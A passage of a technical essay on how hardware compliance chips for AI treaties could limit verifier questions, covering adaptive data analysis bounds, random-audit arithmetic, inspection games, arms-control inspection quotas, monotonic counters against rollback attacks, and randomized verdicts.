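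The proof describes an attack by an analyst who knows the population the data came from but not which n records the system holds. The attack borrows a technique for tracing pirated films, in which each customer's copy carries a different hidden pattern, so the pattern in an illegal copy identifies someone who leaked it. Here, each possible record has its own pattern of 0s and 1s across about n² questions. If the system's answers are accurate, they lean towards the patterns of the records it holds, and the analyst can identify one of those records. The analyst excludes that record from later questions and starts again. After about n rounds, the system has almost no unidentified records left to base its answers on, and the analyst can easily find a question that it gets badly wrong.

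Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the number of questions the attack needs to about n². This is essentially optimal, because simple methods that add noise to each average remain accurate up to roughly that number. They also proved that any practical system that accurately answers about n² adaptive questions is "blatantly non private", meaning that the analyst can recover nearly all its records. These results rely on a standard cryptographic assumption and on records with many attributes. If there are only a few kinds of record, a large enough sample is sufficient to answer every question accurately.

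Theorists have found exceptions by restricting the questions or the data. Dwork and colleagues gave a practical method whose data requirement grows with the number of rounds in which the analyst reacts to earlier answers, but only slowly with the total number of questions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) and other recent work also treat the number of rounds as a main consideration in choosing a method. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that a practical system can answer very many adaptive questions if no record is much more common in the data than expected from a known population.

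The n² figure also assumes that the records are independent of one another. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies correlated data and limits the analyst to questions whose average on a fresh sample would almost always be close to the true average. Even with this limit, methods that add independent noise to each answer fail after roughly n questions. The proof uses an extreme case in which one hidden number determines every record. The analyst asks random questions about one part of the data and scores each candidate number by how well it matches the answers, and the right candidate eventually scores highest.

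Workload records are strongly correlated because the chips on a training job do similar work and each hour of a job looks much like the last. If each of the 1,024 pods in the example counted as one record, it would take 120 years to ask n² questions (about a million) at one an hour, but only six weeks to ask n. This comparison is rough, since it ignores constants and the theorems concern numerical averages rather than verdicts. But it suggests that noise would protect a chip's records less well than the theory of independent samples implies.

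The counting argument behind SparseValidate doesn't require independence. Dwork and colleagues point out that it assumes nothing about how the data arose, beyond the chance that each fixed question fails. The argument also covers any program that returns one bit, including programs the verifier writes, so a fail budget carries over to compliance chips more easily than methods that rely on noise.

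### Valid answers can still reveal a secret

However, this research aims to keep an analyst's conclusions valid, while the operator of a data centre needs secrecy. A method succeeds if the analyst learns correct general facts about the population and isn't misled by accidents of the sample. The operator wants to hide many general facts about its own records, such as how much training it does and when a job began, and a valid verdict can still reveal one of these facts to a rival.

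A short transcript can still reveal a secret. Dwork and colleagues note that limiting output to a few bits does not ensure differential privacy, which forbids revealing even a few bits about any one person in the data. A holdout set could stay statistically reliable for hundreds of questions even if the first answer revealed a one-bit secret.

By the same argument, the transcript count does limit the verifier's chance of guessing a secret. Suppose the verifier could guess the secret with probability p if it received no verdicts. It has one best guess for each possible transcript, and each guess on its own is right with probability at most p. With 45,151 possible transcripts, the verifier's chance of guessing correctly after its 300 questions is therefore at most 45,151 times p. Huh proves a related result for his own method. If an attacker tries to write a description that fits exactly one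 person in the data, the chance of success is at most a blind attacker's chance multiplied by the number of transcripts in which the method updates its picture of the data.

Under this bound, the verifier has less than one chance in 10³³ of identifying a random 128-bit encryption key, and less than one in 600 trillion of identifying the exact positions of eight pods scattered over the site. But for the job's size, which lies in one of 695 intervals, the bound is greater than 1 and so gives no guarantee. The egg-drop search shows that nothing else protects the job's size either.

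Protecting a long secret as a whole still leaves its parts exposed. A verifier with a fail budget of 2 can put the pods in order, ask about longer and longer runs starting from the first pod, and find the first one that belongs to the job in at most 45 questions. If the job's eight pods are adjacent, the verifier has then found all of them.

Random sampling has a similar weakness, because small samples would hide a single customer better than a large project. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, showed that answers remain representative if each question sees only a small random part of the data and has few possible answers. For 300 yes/no questions that each look at 10 random records out of a million, his bound on the information that the answers give about the dataset is less than 0.02 bits in total. But the bound only covers information about which records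 happen to be in the dataset, and it assumes that they are independent draws from a population. If half the records show training, even ten random records will usually reveal that training is common.

The theorems apply more directly to the opposite danger, in which an operator can query the oracle itself. The verifier's secret tests then serve as the holdout. If the operator can submit a workload, see the verdict, adjust the workload and try again, a final "pass" may show only that the operator has learned what the tests detect. A pass on the first attempt is therefore stronger evidence than a pass on the fiftieth. The verifier could record every attempt and, after a set number of fails, open an investigation and replace its tests.

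## How many checks does a treaty need, and how small can the budget be?

A budget of one or two fails protects some of an operator's secrets, but a treaty also needs enough checks to catch cheating. Some rules need few checks. If a treaty limits total training compute, a single question about the total can cover a whole site. Other rules apply to individual pieces of work. To enforce a ban on using an approved model for fraud, for instance, Cankaya's isolated room would have to re-run pieces of work and examine what they produced. Re-running everything would take too much compute, so the verifier would check a random sample.

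### The arithmetic of random checks

Suppose a share p of the work breaks the rules. A randomly chosen piece of work complies with probability 1 − p, and n independently chosen pieces all comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one check lands on a violation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cankaya gives these figures:

| Random checks | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate | If every check passes, the violation rate is below (95% confidence) |
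|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

As a rule of thumb, a verifier who wants a 95% chance of catching violations that occur at rate p needs about 3/p checks. This number doesn't depend on the size of the site, so checks take up a smaller share of a large operator's computing. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 of those chips did nothing but prove that sampled answers were computed as claimed, they could check about 11,000 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. A day without a failed check would show, with 95% confidence, that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, which could still include almost 5 million requests. Sampling limits the share of forbidden work,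 so a treaty meant to prevent a few very dangerous requests would need something else.

The formula assumes that a check never misses a violation. If checks caught only half of them, 300 checks would detect a 1% violation rate about 78% of the time, and the verifier would need 600 to reach 95%. Even sound equipment can fail a check by mistake. If this happened once in 1,000 checks, an audit of 3,000 would produce three false alarms on average and use up a fail budget of 2 about 80% of the time.

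A treaty may not need a 95% chance of detection. Cankaya assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to stay hidden, and cites a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: the threat of detection deters cheating when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it would gain from cheating, a detection chance just above 5% would be enough, and six random checks would provide that against a 1% violation rate. But nobody can measure these losses and gains reliably, and a state that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model might accept a much higher chance of getting caught.

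### An audit-sized budget is too big for secrecy

A verifier who can choose its questions freely needs far fewer of them to learn a secret. The next table compares the two uses of a budget for the undisclosed training job from the earlier sections.

| Question budget | Smallest violation rate that random checks catch with 95% probability | What the same number of freely chosen questions can reveal |
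|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | The job's size to within 1% |
| 29 | 9.8% | Its size, its starting date and the location of its eight adjacent pods |
| 128 | 2.3% | A 128-bit encryption key, if the test can read it |
| 300 | 1% | All of the above, with 143 questions to spare |

No number in the first column suits both sides. Ten questions are enough to reveal the job's size, but if an operator broke the rules in a tenth of its work, ten random checks would miss the violations about one time in three.

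The conflict comes from how the questions are chosen. In a halving search, each verdict gives the verifier a full bit of information. An audit checks whether a randomly drawn piece of work breaks a fixed rule. If the operator complies and the equipment works, all 3,000 verdicts are "pass", whatever secrets the operator has. The verifier learns only that violations are rare, which the treaty entitles it to know. A treaty can therefore allow thousands of checks if a lottery that neither side controls picks the records and the rule stays the same, but only a handful if the verifier decides what to ask.

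Designers have reasons to give the verifier some choice over what to check anyway. In Cankaya's design, the verifier can't tell which traffic fingerprints belong to AI work. He suggests that the operator could publish labels, for example marking one range of fingerprints as the answer to a user's prompt and the next as a file download. The verifier could then concentrate its checks on the traffic that matters. The labels would also help a verifier that wanted to check things the treaty doesn't cover.

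### Quotas in arms control

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over the same kind of number in the early 1960s, when they were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders regarded such visits as a cover for spying. The talks turned to how many visits each side could make in a year.

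On 19 December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. Kennedy replied on 28 December that his negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, down from the 12 to 20 the United States had asked for earlier. The Americans came down to seven in early 1963, but the two sides never agreed on a figure. The treaty they signed that August banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal and required no inspections.

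The disputed visits would have achieved little if inspectors had chosen sites at random. In a hypothetical year with 100 unexplained tremors, one of them a secret test, three random visits would have a 3% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would have done better by visiting the most suspicious tremors, but the freedom to choose where to go also made the visits useful for spying.

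New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year from February 2011: ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, but the host was allowed to cover the warheads, so inspectors learned little more than how many there were.

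According to the US State Department, the two sides carried out 328 inspections in all. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so the two sides had used almost the entire quota in the previous nine years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

As random sampling, this was a weak check. Even if one side had used all ten of its visits to deployed weapons to inspect missiles, its chance of catching a 1% violation rate would have been below 10% in a year and about 60% over nine years. The quota was acceptable partly because the two sides also exchanged detailed data on their forces and watched each other by satellite. A budget for compliance chips could be smaller if power consumption, chip sales or satellite images gave the verifier independent evidence of large hidden projects.

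### Inspection games

Random checking relies on violations occurring independently of the checks, but a cheat can watch the inspector and wait. Mathematicians model this problem with "inspection games". In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors under a test ban. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, and credit Michael Maschler with a more general treatment.

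The smallest interesting game has two periods and one inspection. The operator may violate the treaty once, in either period, and the inspector catches a violation only by inspecting in the same period. The operator knows whether the inspector has already used the inspection. The operator's payoff is 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one, and 0 for compliance. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

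| | Operator violates in period 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | 1, because it can violate safely in period 2 |
| Inspector saves the inspection for period 2 | 1 | 0, because it would get caught in period 2 and so complies |

An inspector with a predictable schedule always loses, because the operator violates in whichever of the two periods has no inspection and gains 1.

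Suppose instead that the inspector inspects in period 1 with probability x. If the operator violates immediately, it loses 1 with probability x and gains 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 − 2x. If it waits, it gains 1 when the inspector has already used the inspection and 0 otherwise, for an average of x. The inspector does best by making these averages equal, at x = 1/3, and the operator then gains 1/3 on average whether it violates immediately or waits. The operator should also violate in period 1 with probability 1/3. When both play this way, the operator complies throughout in four games out of nine, gets away with a violation in four, and gets caught in one.

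The inspector should inspect early with probability 1/3 rather than 1/2, because at 1/2 an operator who waited would gain 1/2. Inspecting early risks choosing the wrong period and also leaves the inspector with no threat of another inspection, so it should inspect early less often than it holds back.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods, inspections and violations. When the operator plans one violation and the gain and the penalty are both 1, its average gain is

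C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

for n periods and m inspections. Over 12 monthly periods, the operator gains 0.85 against one inspection, 0.55 against three, 0.18 against six and 0.01 against nine. Heavier penalties can replace some of the inspections. If getting caught costs the operator 10 instead of 1, three inspections hold its gain to about 0.05. The gain never falls to zero while there are fewer inspections than periods, but a treaty with severe penalties can manage with a much smaller budget.

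The inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so an inspector who can't know how many violations the operator has already committed does just as well as one who can. Once the inspections run out, the operator can cheat safely in every remaining period. The last inspection gives the operator a reason to hold back until it is used, so it has value even if the inspector never uses it.

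The inspector can do better still by publicly committing to a strategy, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls "leadership". It announces the probability of an inspection but not the timing, and a device that both sides can check makes the draw. Von Stengel shows that the operator then complies as long as any inspections remain. This helps because even a detected violation hurts the inspector, since it means the treaty has failed. In the two-period game, if a detected violation hurts the inspector half as much as an undetected one, committing reduces its average loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

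A spent budget is also a danger with compliance chips, because the hardware sits on the operator's premises and the operator can probably count the verifier's questions. But a chip that keeps records lets the verifier ask about earlier periods. In the two-period game, the verifier could wait until both periods were over and toss a coin to decide which one to ask about. It would then catch a single violation half the time, and the operator's average gain would fall from 1/3 to zero. If one question could cover both periods, the verifier would always catch the violation. Keeping records therefore allows a smaller budget if late detection is still useful. It may not be if the operator has already finished training a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere.

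von Stengel also suggests that a treaty could fix how often inspections happen on average instead of how many there are, using a public random draw. If a draw allowed a question on any given day with a probability of 5%, there would be about 18 questions a year, the same as under New START, and only rarely more than 30. The operator would never reach a day on which it knew that the budget was empty, and its secrets would face almost the same limit as under a fixed quota.

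### Counting information instead of questions

A question budget counts all questions equally, although a random audit question usually reveals much less than a well-placed threshold question. A budget could instead limit the total information in the answers. If a random check fails once in 1,000 times, its verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, so 3,000 checks carry about 34 bits. A 34-bit budget would then cover the whole audit but allow only 34 questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. That is far fewer than 3,000, but still more than the 29 that expose the undisclosed job.

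*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) proposes such budgets for AI assistants that handle a user's personal data and deal with outside services such as airlines and payment companies. Before anything leaves the user's machine, a checking program estimates in bits how much the message would help someone guess a protected fact. It adds this estimate to a running total in a tamper-evident ledger, where each signed entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. In the paper's example, a task has a budget of 4 bits, and giving an airline the traveller's name and date of birth uses 2.6. If a message would exceed the budget, the program substitutes a vaguer version or blocks it. Messages to recipients with a lower trust rating use more of the budget, up to four times as much.

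Xie and Li's ledger guarantees that the total charge can't exceed the budget, because the program does simple arithmetic before each release, and they recorded no overruns in 22,585 test runs. Whether the charges are high enough is an empirical question, which they tested by having other models try to guess the secrets. A compliance chip could also add up charges reliably, but somebody would have to set them, and the right charge depends on what the verifier already knows. A rival that has a stolen document and needs only to confirm one detail learns far more from a verdict than the charge might reflect. The cautious choice is to charge a full bit for every verdict, which turns the information budget back into a limit on the number of questions. A fail budget avoids having to estimate charges by limiting the number of possible transcripts. With two permitted fails, 3,000 questions can convey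 at most about 22 bits.

A budget in bits can also sound safer than it is. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) built a ledger for a small AI model that reads a private document while a larger model in the cloud helps it write the answer. The ledger measures, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), how far the private document moves the answer away from what the system would have written without it. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats, less than a third of that, Yuan and colleagues can guarantee only that the cloud's chance of guessing the code stays below 34%.

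The guarantee is this weak because the charge is an average over the possible answers. A system that revealed the whole code in about a third of cases and nothing in the rest could stay within 4 nats. To keep the chance of a correct guess below one in 1,000, the budget would have to be 0.006 nats. In the paper's tests, the code never appeared in an answer at budgets of 4 or 16 nats, but at 16 nats the theorem gives no protection. With yes/no verdicts, an operator can rely on the stricter limit from the previous section. For 300 questions and two permitted fails, it caps the chance of guessing a six-digit code at about 4.5%.

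### Renewing the budget

Treaties last for years, and a yearly quota resets each January. Yuan and colleagues point out that budgets add up across answers about the same data, so ten answers with a budget of 4 nats each can reveal up to 40 nats. They recommend one ledger per document. Compliance chips could similarly attach the budget to a set of records instead of a calendar year. If the records for March came with ten questions, the verifier could ask them at any time but would not get more questions about that month when a new year began.

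This protects facts about a particular period, such as how much training took place, but not lasting secrets. If a treaty allowed 18 free questions a year, as many as New START allowed inspections, a verifier could finish reading a 128-bit key in the eighth year. The operator can prevent this by changing its keys every year, which would leave at least 110 bits of each one unknown. It can't change the location of a building or its best training method so easily, so for these secrets the relevant budget is the total over the life of the treaty. At 18 questions a year, that would be 270 over the 15 years that New START lasted.

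If unused questions expire at the end of the year, the verifier has a reason to ask them all, even if it suspects nothing. If they accumulate, a verifier could save three years' worth and ask 54 in a week, fast enough to follow a running job whose size changes daily. A treaty could allow a limited carry-over, so that the verifier keeps a reserve in case of cheating but can't save enough questions for a long search.

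The renewal schedule also affects when an operator can cheat. If a yearly budget runs out in September, the operator knows it can cheat freely until January, unless next year's questions can cover this year's records. Quarterly budgets would shorten that gap. A lifetime budget with no renewal would be worst for the verifier, because the operator could wait until the last question was used and then ignore the treaty.

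### Several verifiers

As a worst case, Cankaya treats the verifier as a government and all its companies working together to steal the operator's secrets. In a treaty with many members, several governments might also work together in this way. Xie and Li assume from the start that recipients could share what they learn, so their ledger keeps a single total for everything that any recipient learns.

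A single total shared by all states would protect the operator best, but it is open to sabotage. Suppose 20 states share 200 questions about one operator's site, first come, first served. A state friendly to the operator could ask 200 harmless questions in the first week and leave the others with none. Giving each state ten questions of its own would prevent that. If the states used them for random checks and published the verdicts, together they would have about an 87% chance of catching a 1% violation rate. But any three states could secretly pool 30 freely chosen questions, one more than they would need to expose the undisclosed job.

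The members could instead have one international inspectorate ask all the questions, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear material for its members. The inspectorate's staff would know the whole transcript, and no single state could waste the budget. The inspectorate would have to keep the transcript secret from its inspectors' home governments.

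## How would a chip enforce a budget or a rate limit?

To enforce a treaty's question budget, a chip has to count the questions it answers. It needs a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down, and storage that nobody can restore to an earlier state. It also has to check that each question comes from the verifier, so that nobody else can use up the verifier's allowance. A limit per week or month requires a trustworthy clock as well. Bank cards, phones and computers have to count PIN attempts too, because a short PIN is safe only if a thief can't keep guessing.

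### Devices that limit guesses

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so if a bank card locks after three wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random has a 0.03% chance of finding the PIN. Some early smart cards recorded a wrong guess only after checking the PIN, so a thief could cut the power in between and leave no record. Later cards count the attempt before checking the PIN and reset the counter if the PIN is right.

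Phones make the user wait longer as wrong guesses add up, and some eventually lock permanently or erase their data. These limits work only while the phone keeps its record of wrong guesses. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) got around the limit on an iPhone 5c by copying its memory and later restoring the copy, which security researchers call a rollback attack. He used cheap parts from local distributors, although others had called the method infeasible.

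Ten years later, some PCs have the same weakness. Windows typically allows 32 wrong guesses at a login PIN and then one more every ten minutes, so trying every four-digit PIN takes up to 69 days. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) restored the memory that holds the count of wrong guesses and could then try every PIN in at most 40 hours. For a six-digit PIN that protects an encrypted disk, the time fell from 19 years to 20 days. Newer PCs keep a protected counter in a separate memory chip, but electrical interference exposed the secret key in one manufacturer's chips. AMD's processors sent the command to increase the counter without checking that it had increased. Simply writing back an old copy of the memory failed on every Intel computer the team tested but worked on two AMD desktops. When the paper appeared, no manufacturer had committed to fixing the underlying flaws.

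### Restoring an old budget

Several designs for compliance checks rely on a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX. SGX loses its working memory whenever it restarts, so it saves its state to an ordinary disk in an encrypted and signed file. The machine's owner can't read or alter the file but can hand back an older one. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account that holds 300. The customer sends all of it to other people, then restarts the program with the file saved before the payments, and the account holds 300 again.

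Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, attacked a query budget kept by a program they ran inside SGX. The program answered questions about 1,000 census records with random noise added, and deducted each answer from a total budget. When the budget ran out, the attacker restarted the program with the original budget file. Repeating a question up to ten times and averaging the answers cancelled out much of the noise. An attacker could also start two copies of the program from the same file, each with the full budget. Only one of the nine earlier systems that Jin and colleagues reviewed saved its budget to disk, and it had no defence against this attack.

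A program can detect outdated files with a monotonic counter. It writes the counter's value into each file it saves, and after a restart it rejects any file with an older value. But *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that commercial products rarely offer such counters. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system instead of one program, have none and depend on a trusted party outside the machine. *CVM-Store* updates this outside record once per batch of operations, so a dishonest host can still undo the latest batch. A question budget that worked this way would let someone repeat a batch of questions, so a compliance chip should update its counter for every question.

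Counters also wear out. In tests by Matetic and colleagues, Intel's SGX counters took 80 to 250 milliseconds to go up by one and became unusable after 1.05 million writes. At ten questions a week, such a counter would last about 2,000 years. But if the chip also used the counter to protect its log of operations and updated it four times a second, the counter would fail in about three days.

### One question, step by step

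The following sequence adapts one from *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training models on sensitive data. The question numbers and the two signatures are additions for a treaty. Suppose the verifier has asked 40 questions and now sends another.

1. The chip checks that both sides have signed the question and that it carries the number 41.
2. It checks that 41 is within the budget and, under a rate limit, that the verifier has waited long enough.
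3. It raises the counter to 41, saves a fingerprint of the question with it, and reads the counter back to confirm the change.
4. It runs the test on the hidden records.
5. It saves the verdict.
6. It signs the verdict and releases it at a fixed time.

The chip has to raise the counter before it releases the verdict, because otherwise anyone who stopped the chip between the two steps would get an answer that wasn't counted. Jin and colleagues raise the counter between the computation and the release. This protects the answer, but Kirschte and colleagues point out that an attacker can still time the computation, stop the program before it saves anything, and repeat this without limit. In a deliberately tiny test, the running time alone revealed one extra record 29% of the time, with false alarms in 0.2% of cases. Kirschte and colleagues therefore raise the counter before the computation starts.

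Raising the counter before the test runs matters even more if the verifier writes the test. The verifier's program could crash the chip whenever a certain bit of a hidden file is 1. If the counter rose only at the end, the crash would reveal the bit without using up a question. Raising it first makes every question that starts count against the budget.

An accidental power cut after step 3 would use up one of the verifier's questions without giving it a verdict. In the system by Kirschte and colleagues, the machine may then rerun only the latest request, because the request's fingerprint has to match the stored value. The system by Jin and colleagues instead saves the answer and resends it. A compliance chip could rerun the test if it has not yet saved a verdict and resend the verdict if it has. The question must name fixed dates, because if it asked about "the last 30 days", a rerun a week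 later would cover different records and amount to a new question.

The program that enforces the limit also needs protection against being replaced with an older version, which might not contain the limit. Some devices store a minimum version number in secure memory and won't run anything older. Petrie and Aarne describe this feature for the firmware on AI chips.

### Who gains when the count changes

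A phone thief both holds the phone and makes the guesses. In a treaty, the operator holds the chips and the verifier asks the questions, so the counter protects the party with physical access to it. The operator has no reason to wind it back. The verifier does, but would need an insider, its own equipment on the site, or influence over the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that anyone who can certify a manufacturer's keys could make a false system look genuine without having the chip. If the manufacturer were based in the verifier's country, that country's government might use this ability to pass off a counterfeit chip with no counter as genuine, and the operator's systems might release their records to it.

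The operator would benefit from using up the verifier's questions. It could resend the verifier's old signed questions, but the chip would reject them based on their numbers. It could also cut the power during each test. The chip could rerun the test when the power returned, but the treaty would have to treat repeated power cuts as a refusal to cooperate.

A fail budget is easier to exhaust, because the operator controls the activity that the tests examine. If the chip stops answering after two "fails", an operator planning a large secret training run could first commit two trivial breaches, accept a reprimand, and then train without further checks. The last permitted "fail" should therefore trigger an on-site inspection instead of just silencing the chip.

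For the chip's other records, the operator is the one with a reason to tamper. It would gain by erasing part of the log of operations, or the record of its own failed attempts at a secret test, and it has physical possession of the chip. If each signed verdict included the counter's current value and a fingerprint of the log, the verifier could detect that the chip had been returned to an earlier state. The operator could still erase records of work done since the last verdict, so the log would also need protection between questions.

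### Thousands of separate counters

A limit on each chip does little if there are many chips. In the example of the undisclosed training job, each of the site's 1,024 pods has its own guarantee processor. If each one allowed ten questions a week, the verifier could ask 10,240 a week. Many secrets are the same across the site, so the verifier can ask each processor about a different part of the same secret. If all the processors could read the same 128-bit key, the verifier could learn it by asking 128 of them one question each.

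Ansari describes a design for limiting computation that also uses many counters. Up to 10,000 small security blocks on one chip each count down an allowance and separately control circuits that the chip needs. Extra counters strengthen this limit because an attacker would have to defeat all of them, but they weaken a limit on questions because the verifier needs only one processor that will still answer.

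Dividing a single budget among the pods would not work well either, because a budget of 300 would leave most pods with no questions. The site therefore needs a shared count. In the design by Jin and colleagues, the shared record accepts only the next number, so if two processors tried to record question 41 at the same time, one would have to stop.

Keeping the shared count in one device would create a single point of failure. While Werling and colleagues were doing their research, a laptop's counter chip failed and the laptop became unusable, because its processor would not work with a replacement without the old chip's secret key. An operator that wanted to end verification could break the device holding the count and claim it was an accident.

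ROTE spreads the count over many processors instead. Each processor stores its latest counter value with the others and retrieves it from them after a restart. To tolerate f corrupted processors and u that don't respond, the group needs f + 2u + 1 members, so tolerating two of each takes seven. Every new value must reach five of the seven, and any two groups of five share at least three members. At most two of those three are corrupted, so any group of five includes at least one uncorrupted processor with the latest value. On a local network, an update took one or two milliseconds.

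ROTE can't protect the count if someone resets the whole group of processors to its initial state. An operator that owned every processor on the site could do this to erase its log of operations. Some of the processors should therefore belong to the verifier and a neutral state. If the data centre has no outside connection, these should be kept in sealed boxes on the site.

Data centres also replace broken hardware, and a new processor's counter starts at zero, which is another reason to attach the budget to the records. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system that moves programs between machines along with their counters and shuts a program down if its counter does not load correctly.

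### Keeping time

A chip needs a reliable clock to enforce a rate limit, and Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to have a reliable real-time clock. A fast clock helps the verifier, whose next allowance arrives sooner, and a slow or stopped clock helps the operator. If the operator can stop the clock by switching off the power, it can delay the verifier's questions for as long as it likes.

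The chip could count weeks without a clock of its own. Each week, both sides and a neutral party would issue a numbered token, and the chip would accept it if two of the three had signed it. A second monotonic counter would store the latest token's number, so that nobody could reuse an old token. Inspectors could carry the tokens into a data centre with no network connection.

If the budget reset at the start of each week, a verifier could ask ten questions late on Sunday and ten more early on Monday. Twenty questions in an hour would be enough to find the size of the undisclosed job and the location of its eight pods, if they are adjacent. To prevent this, the chip could release one new question roughly every 17 hours and let the verifier save only a few.

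### Slowing the verifier or stopping it

A rate limit slows a search but doesn't end it. If a PC's counter works as intended and a thief can guess a PIN every ten minutes, the thief will still find a four-digit PIN within 69 days. Werling and colleagues recommend making the 32-guess limit permanent, which would hold the thief's chance of success at 0.32% regardless of how long they waited. A PC's owner can reset a forgotten PIN online, but a treaty has no equivalent for a verifier that has run out of questions.

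A limit of ten questions a week allows about 5,200 answers over ten years, enough to reveal forty 128-bit keys or about 650 characters of source code. The table compares this limit with some alternatives, for a verifier that asks as fast as the rules allow and needs 29 answers to learn the undisclosed job's size, starting date and location.

| Limit | Most answers in ten years | When the verifier has its 29 answers | When verification ends |
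|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a week for the whole site | 5,200 | Third week | With the treaty |
| Ten a week for each of 1,024 pods | 5.3 million | First day | With the treaty |
| 300 in total, at any speed | 300 | First day | Possibly on the first day |
| Ten a week, up to 300 in total | 300 | Third week | After 30 weeks |

None of these limits protects the job, but a slow rate helps protect encryption keys if the operator changes them every few weeks. It would also give the operator time to notice a search and object.

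The chip could also make the verifier wait longer after each "fail", as phones do after wrong passcodes. This falls between a rate limit and a cap. Suppose the wait were one week after the first "fail" and doubled after each further one. The verifier could then receive at most ten "fails" in ten years. The ten-question search for the job's size would take at least 31 weeks, because six of its verdicts are "fail". But the delays would be longest when the verifier had the most reason to suspect a breach. A "pass" should not reset the delays, as a correct passcode does on a phone. A correct passcode shows that the user is probably the owner, but a "pass" is no evidence of the verifier's intentions, and the verifier could get one at any time by asking about an absurdly high threshold.

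The chip could also keep two separate counts. Questions that the verifier chooses freely would have a small lifetime cap, while checks picked by a lottery would have only a rate limit and would continue after the verifier reached its cap. The chip could run the lottery by combining random numbers that each side sent it in secret, so that neither side could control the draw. The system by Kirschte and colleagues combines random numbers from each data owner in a similar way.

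## Do randomized answers protect the operator?

Counters and clocks limit how many verdicts the verifier receives. A chip could also make each verdict less informative by adding chance to it. The idea comes from randomized response, a way to ask people about embarrassing or illegal behaviour that the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In a common version, each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A "yes" proves little about any one person, because a quarter of the people with nothing to hide also say it. The survey can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If nobody had done it, about 250 of 1,000 people would say "yes", and if everybody had, about 750 would. A count of 300 is a tenth of the way from 250 to 750, so about 10% of the people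 have done it.

A compliance chip could do the same by releasing the opposite of the true verdict a quarter of the time. But in a survey each person answers once, and the researcher wants only the average. The chip would answer many questions about one secret, so a verifier could average its answers just as a researcher averages people. (The figures below for chips are worked examples and come from no published design.)

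### Searching when a quarter of the answers are false

With true verdicts, the verifier needed ten questions to find which of 695 intervals contained the size of the undisclosed training job. If the chip flips a quarter of its verdicts, all ten are true only 5.6% of the time, and a single false one permanently sends the search into the wrong half. If the verifier instead asked each question 23 times and took the majority answer, it would find the right interval about 95% of the time, using 230 questions.

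Burnashev and Zigangirov published a much better method in 1974. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes methods of this type, which keep a weight for every interval and never rule any out. The weights start equal, and each question uses the threshold that splits the total weight in half. After a "fail", the verifier multiplies the weights above the threshold by 1.5 and those below it by 0.5. After a "pass", it does the reverse. In the example, the first threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, as before. A "fail" raises the probability that the job is above it from 50% to 75%. The next threshold is then 10²⁶ rather than 1.8 × 10²⁶, because the weights are no longer equal. A false verdict moves the weights in the wrong direction, but later verdicts usually move them back.

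The search slows down because each verdict carries less information. If the chip flips a verdict with probability p, the verdict carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is about 0.19 for p = 1/4. Finding one interval among 695 takes about 9.4 bits, so the verifier needs roughly 50 questions. The exact number depends on how often it is willing to be wrong. By a bound that Gretta and Price prove, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 42 questions on average. The formula they report for Burnashev and Zigangirov's method gives at most about 81. At ten questions a week, the search would take two months instead of a week. A cap of 300 questions would let out at most 57 bits instead of 300, so the noise works like a budget about a fifth of the size.

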